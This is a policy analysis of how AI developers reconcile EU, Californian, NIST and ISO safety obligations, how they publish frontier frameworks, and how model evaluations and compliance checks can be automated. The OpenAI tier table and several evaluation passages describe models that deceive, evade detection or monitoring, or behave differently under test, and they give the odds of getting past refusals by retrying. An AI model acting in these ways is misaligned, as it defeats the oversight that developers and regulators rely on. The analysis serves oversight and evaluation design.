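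Even for three-tier systems, the 45.9% reduction in documents is probably too high. Four of the 37 documents, including internal audit results and the EU declaration of conformity, support none of the 12 controls, so the 20 merged records don't replace them. A company that still had to produce all four would have 24 documents, a reduction of 35%.

The catalogue also scores 100% for traceability, meaning that the software found no broken links between obligations, controls and records. However, the catalogue cites ISO controls numbered up to A.18, while the control groups in ISO/IEC 42001 run from A.2 to A.10, so some of the links appear to start from controls that do not exist. The software cannot catch such an error because it checks the catalogue only against itself, but a person could catch it by comparing the catalogue with the standard.

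Butt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They wrote all four test scenarios themselves, without data from any operator, and no independent expert has checked their matches. They plan to have two practitioners separately classify 30 obligations and measure how often they agree. That would be a useful test because every figure depends on the original classification.

When the researchers regrouped the same obligations into eight controls instead of twelve, the structural scores were just as good, so the number of controls is not evidence of quality. They kept twelve because eight would have combined activities that happen at different stages and often have different owners, such as assessing a risk and treating it. With 36 controls, each drew on only one standard, which defeated the purpose of merging the standards.

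Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, published its Unified Control Framework in 2025. The framework links 42 controls to risks as well as to legal requirements, which gives a company a reason to keep a control even after a law changes. Credo AI tested its mapping on Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado repealed and replaced in 2026, according to Dhiman. Butt and colleagues' catalogue has fewer controls, but it specifies more fully who should hold the evidence when several organisations run one system.

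NIST's own crosswalks only list items in its framework beside related passages in other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. This saves a company some reading during the matching step, but the company still has to write the controls, name their owners and decide what counts as evidence.

### What a crosswalk hides

Dhiman objects to crosswalks mainly because they make standards look interchangeable. Two obligations in the same row may differ in legal force, what they govern and what they define as a risk, and better wording cannot remove those differences.

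A table of matching clauses does not show the consequences of ignoring each one, which a compliance team short of time would need to know. In the row for external evaluation, for example, a signatory that skips the evaluation without an exemption weakens its case that it complies with the AI Act, while a company that ignores NIST's item faces no direct penalty.

Because the standards govern different things, they require different evidence. A company-wide policy and proof that staff follow it may satisfy an ISO auditor, but the Code requires a report on the particular model. Dhiman concludes that one control often has to produce both an organisational record and a record for each system, and that mappings are many-to-many.

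The differences over risk are harder to handle. The AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk because their intended purpose appears on a list, while NIST's framework has companies measure risk in context. The frontier standards also differ in which risks they cover. If a company told its outside evaluators to test only for the catastrophic risks in SB 53, they could do that well without ever examining the harmful manipulation that the Code covers. The crosswalk would still show a match, because both standards refer to outside evaluators.

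Dhiman argues mainly from the texts and does not document a company that broke the law because of a crosswalk. The objection is still convincing, because anyone can check the differences by reading the standards. Extra columns in the crosswalk for legal force, subject and type of risk would show these differences, but the company would still have to decide how to handle them.

### When the strictest rule fails

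Butt and colleagues resolve conflicts by taking the strictest requirement that the organisations involved can carry out. This works well for obligations measured on a common scale, such as reporting deadlines or days of access. It also works when one standard details what another states only generally. For technical documentation, they follow the AI Act's Annex IV, which lists the required contents, because a file that meets it can also serve the vaguer ISO and NIST requirements.

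The method doesn't work when neither obligation is stricter, as with the Code and Measure 1.3. In such cases, Butt and colleagues require both. For human oversight, for example, the AI Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented management of the same function. Requiring both is safe if the company has the resources, but no practice can satisfy both obligations if they conflict.

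A strict rule can also use up scarce testing capacity, leaving less for the most dangerous model. Suppose the only qualified laboratory for some risk has time for three evaluations in the next six months. If the rule makes a company send it three minor updates that the Code would exempt, the laboratory will have no time left for a major new model.

Publishing the rule can create another problem, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to have every new model evaluated externally and no evaluator is available, releasing the model would break that promise, even though the Code has an exemption for this situation. A developer that wants the stricter practice can keep it as an internal control and publish the general rule with its exemptions.

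Dhiman's advice to keep a separate verdict under each standard suits cases where the standards define risk differently, as SB 53 and the Code do for a model that helps human hackers. A company can sometimes act on each verdict separately, for example by offering a model through its own servers in the United States and withholding it in Europe. But releasing weights that anyone can download is a single decision, because copies will cross borders, so the company needs a rule for which verdict prevails. If any unacceptable verdict blocks the release, the company is back to applying the strictest rule, though it now has a record of which standard caused the block.

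A third approach is to use a common core of controls with regional add-ons. Dhiman recommends this for legal details that vary by jurisdiction, and it suits differences in recipients, formats and deadlines. The external evaluation can be the core, with a European add-on for the explanation of why the company chose its evaluators and a Californian one for the public statement about their involvement. If California changed its reporting format, staff could update that add-on without changing the evaluation.

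A requirement that changes what the evaluators do belongs in the core rather than an add-on, even if only one region imposes it. If testing for manipulation is in the European add-on, the European team may request it after the main evaluation has ended. The evaluators could then need another twenty business days, and the company would have to delay the European launch or go ahead without the test.

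## How have AI developers written their reconciled practice down?

A company that has merged its obligations into controls must also describe those controls in the framework that SB 53 and the Code of Practice both require. Many developers already had a voluntary framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that did by December 2025. They could adapt it to meet the legal requirements or write a second one. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a second, while Google DeepMind and xAI each use a single framework.

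### Anthropic's split

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. No other major AI company had yet detailed such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for several kinds of risk and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

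Anthropic's older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it said the new document would address SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The older policy would stay voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the voluntary label.

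Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework each include risks that the other does not. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all of these. The voluntary policy has a threshold for models that automate research and development, which Anthropic does not list among the compliance framework's risks.

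The December announcement did not mention harmful manipulation either. By July 2026, Anthropic listed it among the risks the compliance framework covers on its Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices. That risk category comes from the Code, so the framework now seems to address European duties as well as Californian ones.

### One text for California and the EU

OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework (Microsoft has a separate document with the same name). OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, and that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

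OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow. It is also the public summary, under the Code, of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which may therefore contain material that the public text omits.

OpenAI defines "systemic risk" broadly enough to cover the two laws' different definitions of danger. The term means foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Those figures come from SB 53, but OpenAI gives them as examples rather than a minimum, so election interference that caused no deaths could still count.

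OpenAI's definition is slightly narrower than SB 53's. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards the 50-person threshold, while OpenAI mentions only deaths, so an attack that blinded 60 people would have to qualify under the general phrase "severe harm". This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI also explains that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, but an employee who read only the definition could miss that serious injuries count.

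OpenAI takes its four risk categories from the Code: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It fits the risks listed in California's SB 53 into these categories. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would amount to one of the crimes SB 53 names (murder, assault, extortion or theft) if a human did it. For cyber offence, OpenAI uses the Code's definition, which is broader than SB 53's and includes helping a human hacker.

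OpenAI merges several procedures in the same way. One report on each model serves as both the Code's model report and California's transparency report. For incidents, OpenAI has an internal response plan with broad definitions chosen for operational use, and staff check each incident against each law's reporting criteria. This should keep them from missing a reportable incident because the laws' definitions differ. Legal responsibility is still divided between OpenAI OpCo LLC, for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, for compliance with the Code.

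OpenAI makes a looser promise about outside experts. It writes that it "may" seek their input, including from independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires independent evaluation unless an exemption applies. OpenAI still has that duty as a signatory, but it has not made a commitment to independent evaluation that California could enforce.

### Tiers for three risks out of four

OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each category except harmful manipulation. In shortened form, they are:

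| | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes multi-step tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| Tier 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks; can reliably evade many kinds of detection |
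| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

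The Code, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk a company identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI identifies harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but publishes no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is new, and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

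This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and scale, which a test of the model alone would not reproduce. However, monitoring a model after release cannot help a company decide whether to release it. Google DeepMind works in the same young field and has still written down a threshold, also marked exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, to the point where severe harm is reasonably likely to follow. This would be hard to measure because the wording does not specify how much change is substantial, but it at least gives testers a capability to test for.

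OpenAI's other tiers have gaps too. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement. The upper CBRN tiers give only biological and chemical examples. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that obtaining fissile material is a large barrier anyway. Of the four categories, only cyber offence has a full set of tiers and no such caveat.

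### What stayed in the Preparedness Framework

For biological and chemical threats, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework's second version almost word for word, so the same tests can serve both documents. The documents differ more in what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
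| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Does not depend on legal compute thresholds | Frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the AI Act |
| Risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Effect of reaching a threshold | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | No fixed effect; the tiers inform a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
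| Status | Voluntary | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |

Suppose a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology halfway through training. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards then, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Frontier Governance Framework has general protections for unreleased weights, but no rule tied to the Critical threshold. Its risk assessment process covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight. If staff continued training without the extra safeguards, they would violate company policy, but California would have no corresponding commitment to enforce.

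The Preparedness Framework tracks a narrower set of risks. It covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and net new, among other conditions. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to limiting the framework to specific, measurable dangers. Harmful manipulation would have difficulty meeting the measurability condition because OpenAI has not yet worked out how to assess it. The law therefore pushed OpenAI to write about a risk that its own criteria would probably have excluded.

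### Anthropic's public crosswalk

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is the closest thing to a published crosswalk among these companies. It describes the company's practices by area and ends most entries with a list of "Related Commitments". Anthropic says that working with several voluntary frameworks showed it how much they overlap. The July 2026 version has 20 of these lists, which cite nine sets of commitments. Thirteen lists cite the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and five cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. Narrower pledges, on subjects such as elections and terrorist content, are listed with the relevant practices.

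The hub's lists help a reader who wants to know why Anthropic does something. They are less useful for checking whether Anthropic keeps a particular promise, because they name whole documents instead of individual obligations. For instance, the hub cites the Seoul commitments beside the Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework, but does not specify which provision of the policy or the framework meets the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. The match is no longer obvious, because the 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped its commitment to pause.

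The page also starts from Anthropic's practices and matches commitments to them, so a commitment with no matching practice would not appear. It covers voluntary commitments and mentions SB 53 only when describing the compliance framework.

### Companies that kept one document

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, began as a voluntary policy in May 2024. The company has since rebuilt it around steps that resemble the Code's, from identifying risks to determining whether they are acceptable. It also added tests for whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of GovAI's staff, tentatively welcomes the absence of a separate compliance framework and considers the separate frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. It also finds that the clearer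 process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

xAI also has one document, but has changed which standard it writes for. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with SB 53. The June 2026 version, from xAI (2026), does not name the Californian law. It takes its terminology and its four risk categories from the Code, which it cites in footnotes. SB 53 does not depend on a framework naming it, so this does not show that xAI has stopped complying, but it leaves outsiders to do the matching themselves.

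The new version also refers to risk tiers that it never defines, a problem that a crosswalk might have caught. In the passage on accepting the remaining risk, xAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". Without defined tiers, nobody outside xAI can check this step. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's document from a month earlier, which defines tiers for three of its four categories. xAI may have borrowed the sentence, or both companies may have drawn on a common source.

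Meta and Microsoft have each continued an earlier frontier framework. Meta announced a broader and more rigorous version of its original policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. It defines none for harmful manipulation, which fits Meta's decision not to sign the Code.

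Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers only highly capable models and leaves the rest to the company's wider governance programme, which has its own rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the Standard's latest edition absorbs previously standalone policies and separates core requirements from those for particular scenarios. This structure is much like a common core with add-ons, although Microsoft divides its add-ons by use rather than by region.

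### Is a second document worth having?

The companies say they have two documents to give themselves more freedom. OpenAI wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to follow its own evolving practice, so the framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Anthropic wants room to describe better practice than regulators require. Neither company cites legal liability, but it is an obvious reason under SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties over the commitments in their frameworks.

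Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the statutory framework matters most for ambitious goals. Anthropic's voluntary policy now comes with a roadmap of safety targets, including research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic calls the targets ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. If the targets were in the statutory framework, the company's lawyers would have good reason to weaken or delete them. A separate policy is also easier to revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in a statutory framework it would have had to publish a justification for every material change.

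The protection is incomplete because SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them, as ZwillGen notes. That ban would seem to cover a voluntary policy that claims a safeguard is in place when it is not. A separate document therefore protects a company that misses a goal better than one that misdescribes its practice. OpenAI's legal framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment, so California's Attorney General could argue that OpenAI is legally required to follow the appendix.

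Critics can fairly object that the split between legal and voluntary documents puts the firmest promises, such as OpenAI's rule for Critical models, where no regulator can enforce them. Anthropic is a partial exception, because its legal document still covers cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that its voluntary one has dropped. There, the law preserved public commitments that might otherwise have disappeared.

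It is also unclear whether a single document would be stronger. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found "weak teeth" in the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a group that includes both designs. The frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. Google DeepMind's single framework recommends security levels for dangerous models, but lets the company proceed if it judges some other level adequate. SB 53 does not seem to explain this wording, because earlier versions that Google DeepMind published before the law took effect also only recommended a level.

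Moving a promise into the legal document would also achieve less than it seems to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An enforceable promise about what happens during training achieves little if nobody outside the company learns that staff broke it.

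The other drawback is that staff have two sets of rules to follow. Much of the work overlaps. OpenAI's two documents use the same biological thresholds, and Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports contain broadly the same information as the reports that SB 53 and the Code require. But the documents also differ. A small model that is unusually good at biology could fall under the Preparedness Framework alone, while a large model that is unusually persuasive could need attention only under the Frontier Governance Framework. An evaluation team that used only one of these frameworks would miss one of the models.

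A single framework can avoid this, as METR's template does by drawing on both voluntary policies and the Code. A company that prefers two documents needs a table showing whether each promise appears in both and which version staff should follow. OpenAI says only that its two frameworks overlap "in some areas", and Anthropic's hub does not compare its two documents promise by promise. Unless the companies have such a table internally, an employee who notices a difference has to ask someone which rule applies.

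## Which tasks should be automated and which need people?

Whether a company keeps one framework or two, its staff have to evaluate what the model can do and check whether the company has met its obligations. A developer whose model scores near zero on every test of dangerous ability can still breach the Code of Practice by sending the AI Office a report late. Filing every document on time also doesn't ensure that the developer's tests would detect a dangerous ability.

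Software can do part of both model evaluation and compliance checking. An error in an automated evaluation may let a dangerous model reach users. If an automated compliance check is wrong, the company may believe it is complying with a law that it is breaking, and stop looking for violations.

### What the official guidance covers

NIST released draft American guidance on automated evaluation, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

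The draft covers benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its practices fall into three groups: choosing an objective and a benchmark that suits it, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

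Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. Under the draft, evaluators should make results comparable between models, keep test conditions close to real use and control costs. They should also qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. The Princeton researchers endorse the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on how often a model succeeds and includes too little on how consistently it does so.

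Two models can have the same accuracy even if one fails the same tasks on every run and the other fails different tasks each time. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. In the group's study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

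The objection matters even more for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can retry. If a model gives working instructions in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing them at least once. An evaluator who asked each question only once would usually see a safe answer.

The second main document is *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It builds on NIST's draft and adds advice for third-party evaluators. Much of it concerns how a score can mislead. A model may find the answers online, or behave differently because it recognises a test. The company hosting it may be running a degraded version. The network therefore advises evaluators to keep full logs and read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, instead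 of relying on the average score.

The network also wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate. Once a team has settled on automated scoring, it tends to measure what a program can score, which may not be what it wanted to know. Evaluators who do automate scoring should compare the program's marks with human marks on a representative sample. The network regards automated tests as a complement to other methods, particularly useful as a baseline or a screen.

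The guidance covers only part of what a frontier developer has to test. It leaves out safeguard red-teaming, in which testers try to get round a model's protections, and evaluations of agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks. It also leaves out expert assessments of specialised skills, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. For agents, the network refers readers to NIST's draft and other work, and it will give them particular attention in its next round of guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, coordinates the network.

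A company that followed the document closely would therefore have well-run benchmarks but no guidance on the evidence that is usually decisive in judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The members had already published a list of what they agreed on in February, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that every evaluation needs a stated purpose, that others should be able to repeat it, and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty. They left five questions open:

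- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, people and time are short?
- How much should they publish about methods that could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, and not just the model inside it?

Individual members have since proposed answers, but the network has not adopted them as common positions. The French institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform, then starting with lightweight tests and testing more thoroughly where they show a signal. The Singaporean institute suggests combining fixed rules, AI graders and human graders when testing whole systems. A signatory to the Code has less freedom on risk models, because the Code already requires it to write risk scenarios.

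### Criteria for automating a test

A developer has to decide test by test, and the problems that the guidance describes suggest four criteria.

A test can be automated only if its target has a stable definition, so that testers can state in advance what success would look like. OpenAI has this difficulty with harmful manipulation, because it has not defined levels of the ability for a test to detect.

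A program also has to score the answers reliably. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. For free text, evaluators often use another AI model as the grader, and its mistakes may all run in the same direction. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, points out that a grader counting refusals can systematically misclassify answers. Adding questions averages out random errors but does not reduce systematic ones. People have to find those by checking a sample of the graded answers.

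Automating a test is worth the effort when it will be run often, because much of the expert work comes at the start. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level reviewers checked, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Testing a single model would rarely justify that much preparation, but Scale has since run DualChem on about 30. Repeated use also makes a test less useful over time, since questions that become public can end up in the training data of later models. Scale keeps the DualChem data private for this reason.

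The last criterion is how much harm a missed danger could cause. When the potential harm is great, the task can still be automated, but a good result from a program should not be the only basis for judging a model safe. The same program can be adequate for deciding which models people should examine first.

The table applies these criteria to four common tests.

| Test | Stable target? | Reliable automatic scoring? | Repeated often? | What a miss could mean | Who should do it |
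| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge benchmark | Yes, but narrower than the danger | Yes, for multiple choice | Every new version | The company skips deeper tests of a dangerous model | Software, with people checking questions and transcripts |
| Refusal test | Yes, for requests already on the list | Mostly | Every change to model or safeguards | A known attack works again | Software, with people checking a sample |
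| Expert red-teaming | No; the aim is to find what nobody has listed | No | Major models and safeguards | A new attack reaches the public | People, with software to help |
| Human uplift study | Yes | Only in part | Rarely | The company misjudges how much the model helps | People |

Knowledge benchmarks are the easiest evaluations to automate and also the easiest to overinterpret. DualChem is meant to show how much a novice could gain from a model, but it scores only the model's answers and doesn't test whether a novice could use them. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Whether that is enough to help someone complete a synthesis depends on the person's practical skill and equipment, and on which answers were wrong.

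Refusal tests suit automation because engineers can accidentally weaken a safeguard while changing something else, and a program can repeat thousands of old requests overnight. The pass mark has to be strict because even if a safeguard refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

Some requests have no obviously correct response. DualChem's questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and the models answered most of them even when they identified both uses. Counting every answer as a failure would penalise a model for helping ordinary chemists. The models' severity ratings also differed significantly from the experts', which is a good reason not to let a model grade severity unchecked.

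Expert red-teamers look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of, so a company cannot write the scoring rule beforehand. It can still automate generating variations on an attack, searching transcripts and recording results. Once an expert has found an attack that works, engineers can add it to the refusal test so the expert need not look for it again.

A human uplift study compares people with and without access to the model. It has a clear target, and some outcomes are easy to score, such as whether a participant completed a laboratory procedure. But the study requires human participants, who need days or weeks, and replacing them with simulated users would turn it into another benchmark.

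Official guidance is thinnest for this kind of evaluation, though a NIST draft may change that. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* opened for comment on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order now requires federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

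Uplift studies and benchmarks are more useful together. If a company runs both on several models, it can see which benchmark scores went with real help for novices and use that to decide what score should cause concern. Without an uplift study, the company is largely guessing at that score.

### What a benchmark score measures

Even a well-scored benchmark doesn't show how far its result extends beyond its own questions. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which separates two meanings of accuracy: benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

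Benchmark accuracy is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, averaged over the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is the same chance averaged over all the similar questions that the test could have included. Repeating the test makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more and more precise, because the only uncertainty in that estimate comes from how the model's answers vary between runs. Repetition can't show whether the test happened to contain unusually easy questions, so some uncertainty about generalized accuracy always remains.

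For example, a model that answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly on every run has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 83%. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions. If the developer had decided that 88% would be worrying, the model would appear to be below that level, but the developer could not rule out that it had reached 88%. With the same score on 600 questions, the interval would be roughly 80% to 86%, and the developer could rule out 88%, at least for questions of that kind.

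A danger threshold normally concerns a kind of task, including questions a novice might ask that aren't in the test, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure. Benchmark accuracy is more useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

The difference affects the Code's exemption for similarly safe models, which depends partly on benchmark scores. Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that the old and new models are equally capable, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A company would do better to give both models the same questions, run them several times, and look at which answers changed.

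Good testing practice can also shrink the sample. Testers adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance out of a model, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the reported score, the score will be too high. The network suggests trying ideas on two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the test, and keeping 20–30% for the final result. It says these proportions are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each part matters more. A benchmark of 300 questions would leave about 75 for the final result, which would widen the interval around a score of 83% from about 78–87% to about 73–90%.

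Keller and colleagues also show how generalized linear mixed models can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On three benchmarks with 22 AI models, this method often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the difficulty that writers assigned to a set of hard science questions was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer that builds a test from questions its experts consider advanced should therefore check that those questions separate stronger models from weaker ones.

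### Screening first, experts second

Developers can avoid depending entirely on automated tests by following them with expert evaluation. OpenAI describes a similar approach in its Frontier Governance Framework. Before deploying each covered model, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" that measure proxies for dangerous ability. It decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold.

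For OpenAI, a low score on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. To validate the findings, OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, consultations with specialists and costly third-party evaluations. People then make what it calls a holistic judgement, which takes into account how sound the tests were.

When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also treats the ability its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound, since users may find better methods later. Both practices reduce the chance of missing a danger, but they can lead to safeguards on a model that did not need them.

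In its framework's description of the process, OpenAI does not say which scores would cause concern or whether experts examine a model that scores low on every test. Whether they do largely determines how many dangerous models such a system would miss.

Suppose a company produces 40 model updates a year, and 4 of them exceed a threshold. Its automated screen catches 95% of those 4 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 36. Experts examine only the flagged updates.

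On average, the screen correctly flags 3.8 updates a year and wrongly flags 7.2, so the experts examine 11 updates instead of 40. The screen misses a dangerous update about once every five years.

These figures are averages. If the errors are independent, the company has a 19% chance of missing at least one dangerous update in any single year. But the errors may well be correlated, because updates often share a base model. A weakness in the screen that hides one update's abilities could also hide those of the next three, so the misses might come in a cluster after many years without any.

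Changing one or two of the assumptions gives quite different results:

| Assumptions | Updates experts examine each year | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous updates missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 11 | 35% | One every 5 years |
| Screen catches only 80% | About 10 | 31% | One every 15 months |
| Screen catches 99% but wrongly flags 50% | 22 | 18% | One every 25 years |
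| Only 1 of the 40 updates is over the threshold | About 9 | 11% | One every 20 years |
| 20 of the 40 are over the threshold | 23 | 83% | One a year |
| 120 updates, 12 over the threshold | 33 | 35% | One every 20 months |

The second row is the most worrying because the screen misses four times as many dangerous updates while the experts' workload hardly changes. A company that tracks only how many updates it sends to experts would notice little difference between this screen and a good one.

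The fifth row shows that a screen can become less useful without changing. As models approach a threshold, more updates will be over it, so the same screen misses more of them and saves less expert time. A company that knows a model is over a threshold should treat its successors as over it too, unless it has evidence otherwise. The screen is then useful only for models still thought to be below the threshold.

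Any cut-off score for flagging a model trades the cost of expert evaluations against the risk of missed updates. Lowering the cut-off moves the company from the first row towards the third. Experts examine 11 more updates a year and the company misses 0.16 fewer, which is about 69 extra evaluations for each miss prevented. If each evaluation costs $200,000, an invented figure, preventing one miss costs roughly $14 million. A single incident that counts as catastrophic under SB 53 can cost over $1 billion. On these figures, the stricter screen pays for itself if a missed update has more than about a 1.4% chance of causing such an incident.

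Another drawback of the stricter screen is that more than four in five of its flags are wrong, and experts who keep finding nothing may start to look less carefully. This is a familiar problem with automated clinical alerts in hospitals. The experts may also have to rush if too many flags arrive at once.

Experts also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the dangerous updates they examine, the company misses 0.4 dangerous updates a year when experts examine every update and 0.58 when they examine only those the screen flags. Experts account for most of the misses in the second case, so improving their evaluation could do more good than improving the screen.

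The screen's 95% catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. With four dangerous updates a year, the company would have only 20 cases after five years. Even if experts examined all 20 and found that the screen had caught 19, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to tell a poor screen from an excellent one.

If experts examine only flagged updates, the company will not learn about the misses. It could send them a few unflagged updates chosen at random, but with 0.2 misses among 29 unflagged updates a year, they would rarely find one. The company could get more cases by testing the screen on older models that experts have already assessed, or by training versions of a model to have the dangerous ability, or to hide it, and checking whether the screen flags them. Neither method guarantees that the screen will work on the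 next model, so the company should treat any single catch rate as a rough estimate.

### Software that checks compliance

Automated compliance tools work from the standards themselves. Some turn a law into tests of a model, and others compare a company's documents with the law. Both have to match legal text to whatever the software examines, so an error in that matching affects every result.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) is the clearest attempt to turn a law into tests. It translates the AI Act's requirements into technical ones and matches those to existing benchmarks. For example, its test suite scores a model's resistance to cyberattacks and links that score to the Act's articles on security. Running the suite on 12 popular language models revealed important shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks.

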